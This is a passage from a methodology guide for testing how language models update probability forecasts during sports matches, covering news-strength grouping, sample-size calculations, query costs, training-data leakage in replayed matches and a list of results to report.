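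After the kick, the tester can ask again with the real log and compare the answer with the hypothetical one. The two may differ for good reasons. For example, the real log might include an injury to the goalkeeper that the hypothetical question left out. Using the same bare line about the goal in both prompts removes most of these differences.

Any remaining gap suggests that the model handles hypotheticals and live updates differently. It may do the arithmetic carefully for a neat hypothetical but respond to vivid wording in a match report, or stay close to its earlier forecasts in a conversation. So a model can pass the branching check and still update badly during a match.

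### Sort the news by strength in advance

The tester should report response slopes for weak and strong news separately, because overreaction to one and underreaction to the other can cancel out in an average. The card players overreacted to news weaker than about 0.6 in log-odds and underreacted to stronger news. For the basketball fans, the switch came at about 0.2. This suggests three groups: weak news below 0.2, strong news above 0.6, and a middle group where the two experiments found opposite errors.

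A score-and-clock model can assign the groups from the match state and the type of event. For example, if no one scores between 30 and 25 minutes left, the home team's chance in the Poisson example falls from 26.7% to 24.3%, which is weak news with a strength of 0.12.

Sorting by the observed change in the betting price would bias the result. Some price changes look large only because of an error in the price, and even a perfect forecaster would seem to underreact to them.

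Testing responses to weak news also takes many more updates. If the model's answers have a standard deviation of 3 points near 50%, the change between two answers has a standard deviation of about 0.17 in log-odds. For news with a strength of 0.1, measuring the slope with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 290 updates, or about 58 if the tester averages five answers at each checkpoint. For a goal with a strength of 2, this noise is negligible. The tester should divide the average change in the forecasts by the average change in the benchmark, because slopes calculated from single updates on weak news can be extremely large or small.

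Each group needs two benchmarks, a score-and-clock model and a betting price, because they fail in different ways. A slope clearly below 1 against both is good evidence of underreaction. A slope of 1.1 against the price and 1.0 against the model probably means the market was slow to react.

### How many matches

In the three-period game, the forecaster who gives the first scorer 65% has an average excess movement of −0.03 per game, with a standard deviation of 0.075. For a test at the 5% level to detect this 80% of the time, the number of games needed is:

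(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.075 ÷ 0.03)² = 49

With 25 games, the figure given earlier, the average is expected to be two standard errors from zero, but the test would still miss the error about half the time.

Real matches vary more. If a perfect forecaster starts at 50% and moves in small steps, its excess movement has a standard deviation of about 0.20 per match (the square root of 1/24). Detecting forecasts that move 20% too much, like those of the geopolitical volunteers, would therefore take about 130 matches, more than the 104 in a World Cup. Detecting forecasts that move 7% too little, like FanGraphs's, would take about 1,070.

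Repeating the questions doesn't much reduce the number of matches needed, because most of the variation comes from the matches themselves. Comparing two conditions on the same matches requires fewer, because much of that variation cancels out. Estimating response slopes also requires fewer matches, but the estimates depend on the benchmark being right.

The cost of the queries is manageable. The three price conditions with fresh prompts and the two other formats without prices make five conditions. With 100 matches, 12 checkpoints per match and five answers per condition at each checkpoint, the test needs 30,000 prompts. Potash paid $4 for 1,590 prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and $70 for the same number to Grok 4.7. At those rates, 30,000 prompts would cost about $75 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $1,300 with Grok 4.7, although long conversations would cost more.

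### Leakage in replayed matches

Replaying old matches gives a larger sample, but the model may have read about them in training, and telling it to forget doesn't work well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. Without the instruction, the models had much better Brier scores on questions resolved before their training ended than on later ones. The instruction removed only 48% of that gap.

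Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. In 98.8% of cases, the models trained to reason didn't refer to later events in their reasoning, yet their remaining gap was larger than that of the other models.

Some of the gap may not be leakage, because models legitimately have more information about periods close to the end of their training (Zhang and Stadie, 2026, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*). The usual before-and-after comparison suggested leakage in four of the five leading models that Zhang and Stadie tested, even though every question had resolved after the models' training ended.

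Leakage is especially harmful to a test of updating because it can look like underreaction. Zhang and Stadie model a leaked forecast as a mixture:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × result

Here the result is 1 or 0, and w is the weight on the remembered result. Suppose w is 0.3 and the honest forecasts are perfect. When the home team scores with 30 minutes left, the honest forecast rises from 26.7% to 73.3%. If the team went on to win, the leaked forecast rises from 48.7% to 81.3%, a response slope of 0.75. The slope is the same if the team didn't win. Over a match that starts at 50%, the leaked forecasts would show only 54% of the movement that their initial uncertainty implies.

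The Brier score would meanwhile fall by about half, so the model's forecasts would look excellent overall, but it would seem to underreact to new information. A model that actually overreacts could appear to update correctly. Under this formula, leakage also improves scores most on surprising results that got plenty of coverage, such as famous late comebacks, which are the matches most likely to reveal overreaction.

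The safest replays are of matches played after the model's release. The stated end of a model's training is a less reliable cutoff, and the 2025 paper by Paleka and colleagues suggests that the true date may be a few months later. The paper also reports that searches restricted to old dates returned pages with newer information, so the model shouldn't have search tools.

A model may recognize a well-known match from the minutes of its goals, even if the tester changes the team names. Wen and Gui's *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks* describes such masking as only a partial control. If the test must use older matches, the tester can run the same replay on a model whose training ended before those matches, although the two models may also differ in how well they update.

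The choice of matches can leak information too. A tester who picks memorable matches will include too many comebacks, and a perfect forecaster would then seem to overreact to early leads. Using every match in a season avoids this.

Invented matches avoid leakage completely. The tester can generate goals from the Poisson model and tell the AI model the scoring rates, so the tester knows the correct probability at every moment. The tester should also run the analysis on three artificial forecasters: one that is perfect, one that overreacts and one that always answers 50%. Akke and colleagues did a similar check with a simulated Bayesian. If the analysis can't distinguish these three, it won't be able to diagnose errors in a language model's updates.

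### What to report

Five conditions, two benchmarks and two groups of news (weak and strong) produce 20 response slopes, and chance alone would make about one of them look significant at the 5% level. The tester should therefore name one main result before the first match. The published results should include at least the following:

- the model version and release date, the number of matches and checkpoints, and the number of invalid answers
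- the variation between repeated answers, and the changes at no-news checkpoints
- average forecasts before and after goals, next to both benchmarks, so that readers can tell a wrong start from a wrong response
- response slopes for weak and strong news in each condition
- excess movement, corrected for random variation, with standard errors that treat the match as the unit
- the average final error for teams that are ahead, level and behind, which catches a model that ignores the score
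- the gaps in the branching check, and the differences between hypothetical and live answers
- Brier scores for the model, the market, a score-and-clock model and a forecaster who never updates
- the losing side's peak probabilities and a Kelly comparison, if the forecasts are frequent enough
- every prompt and answer, with its timestamps
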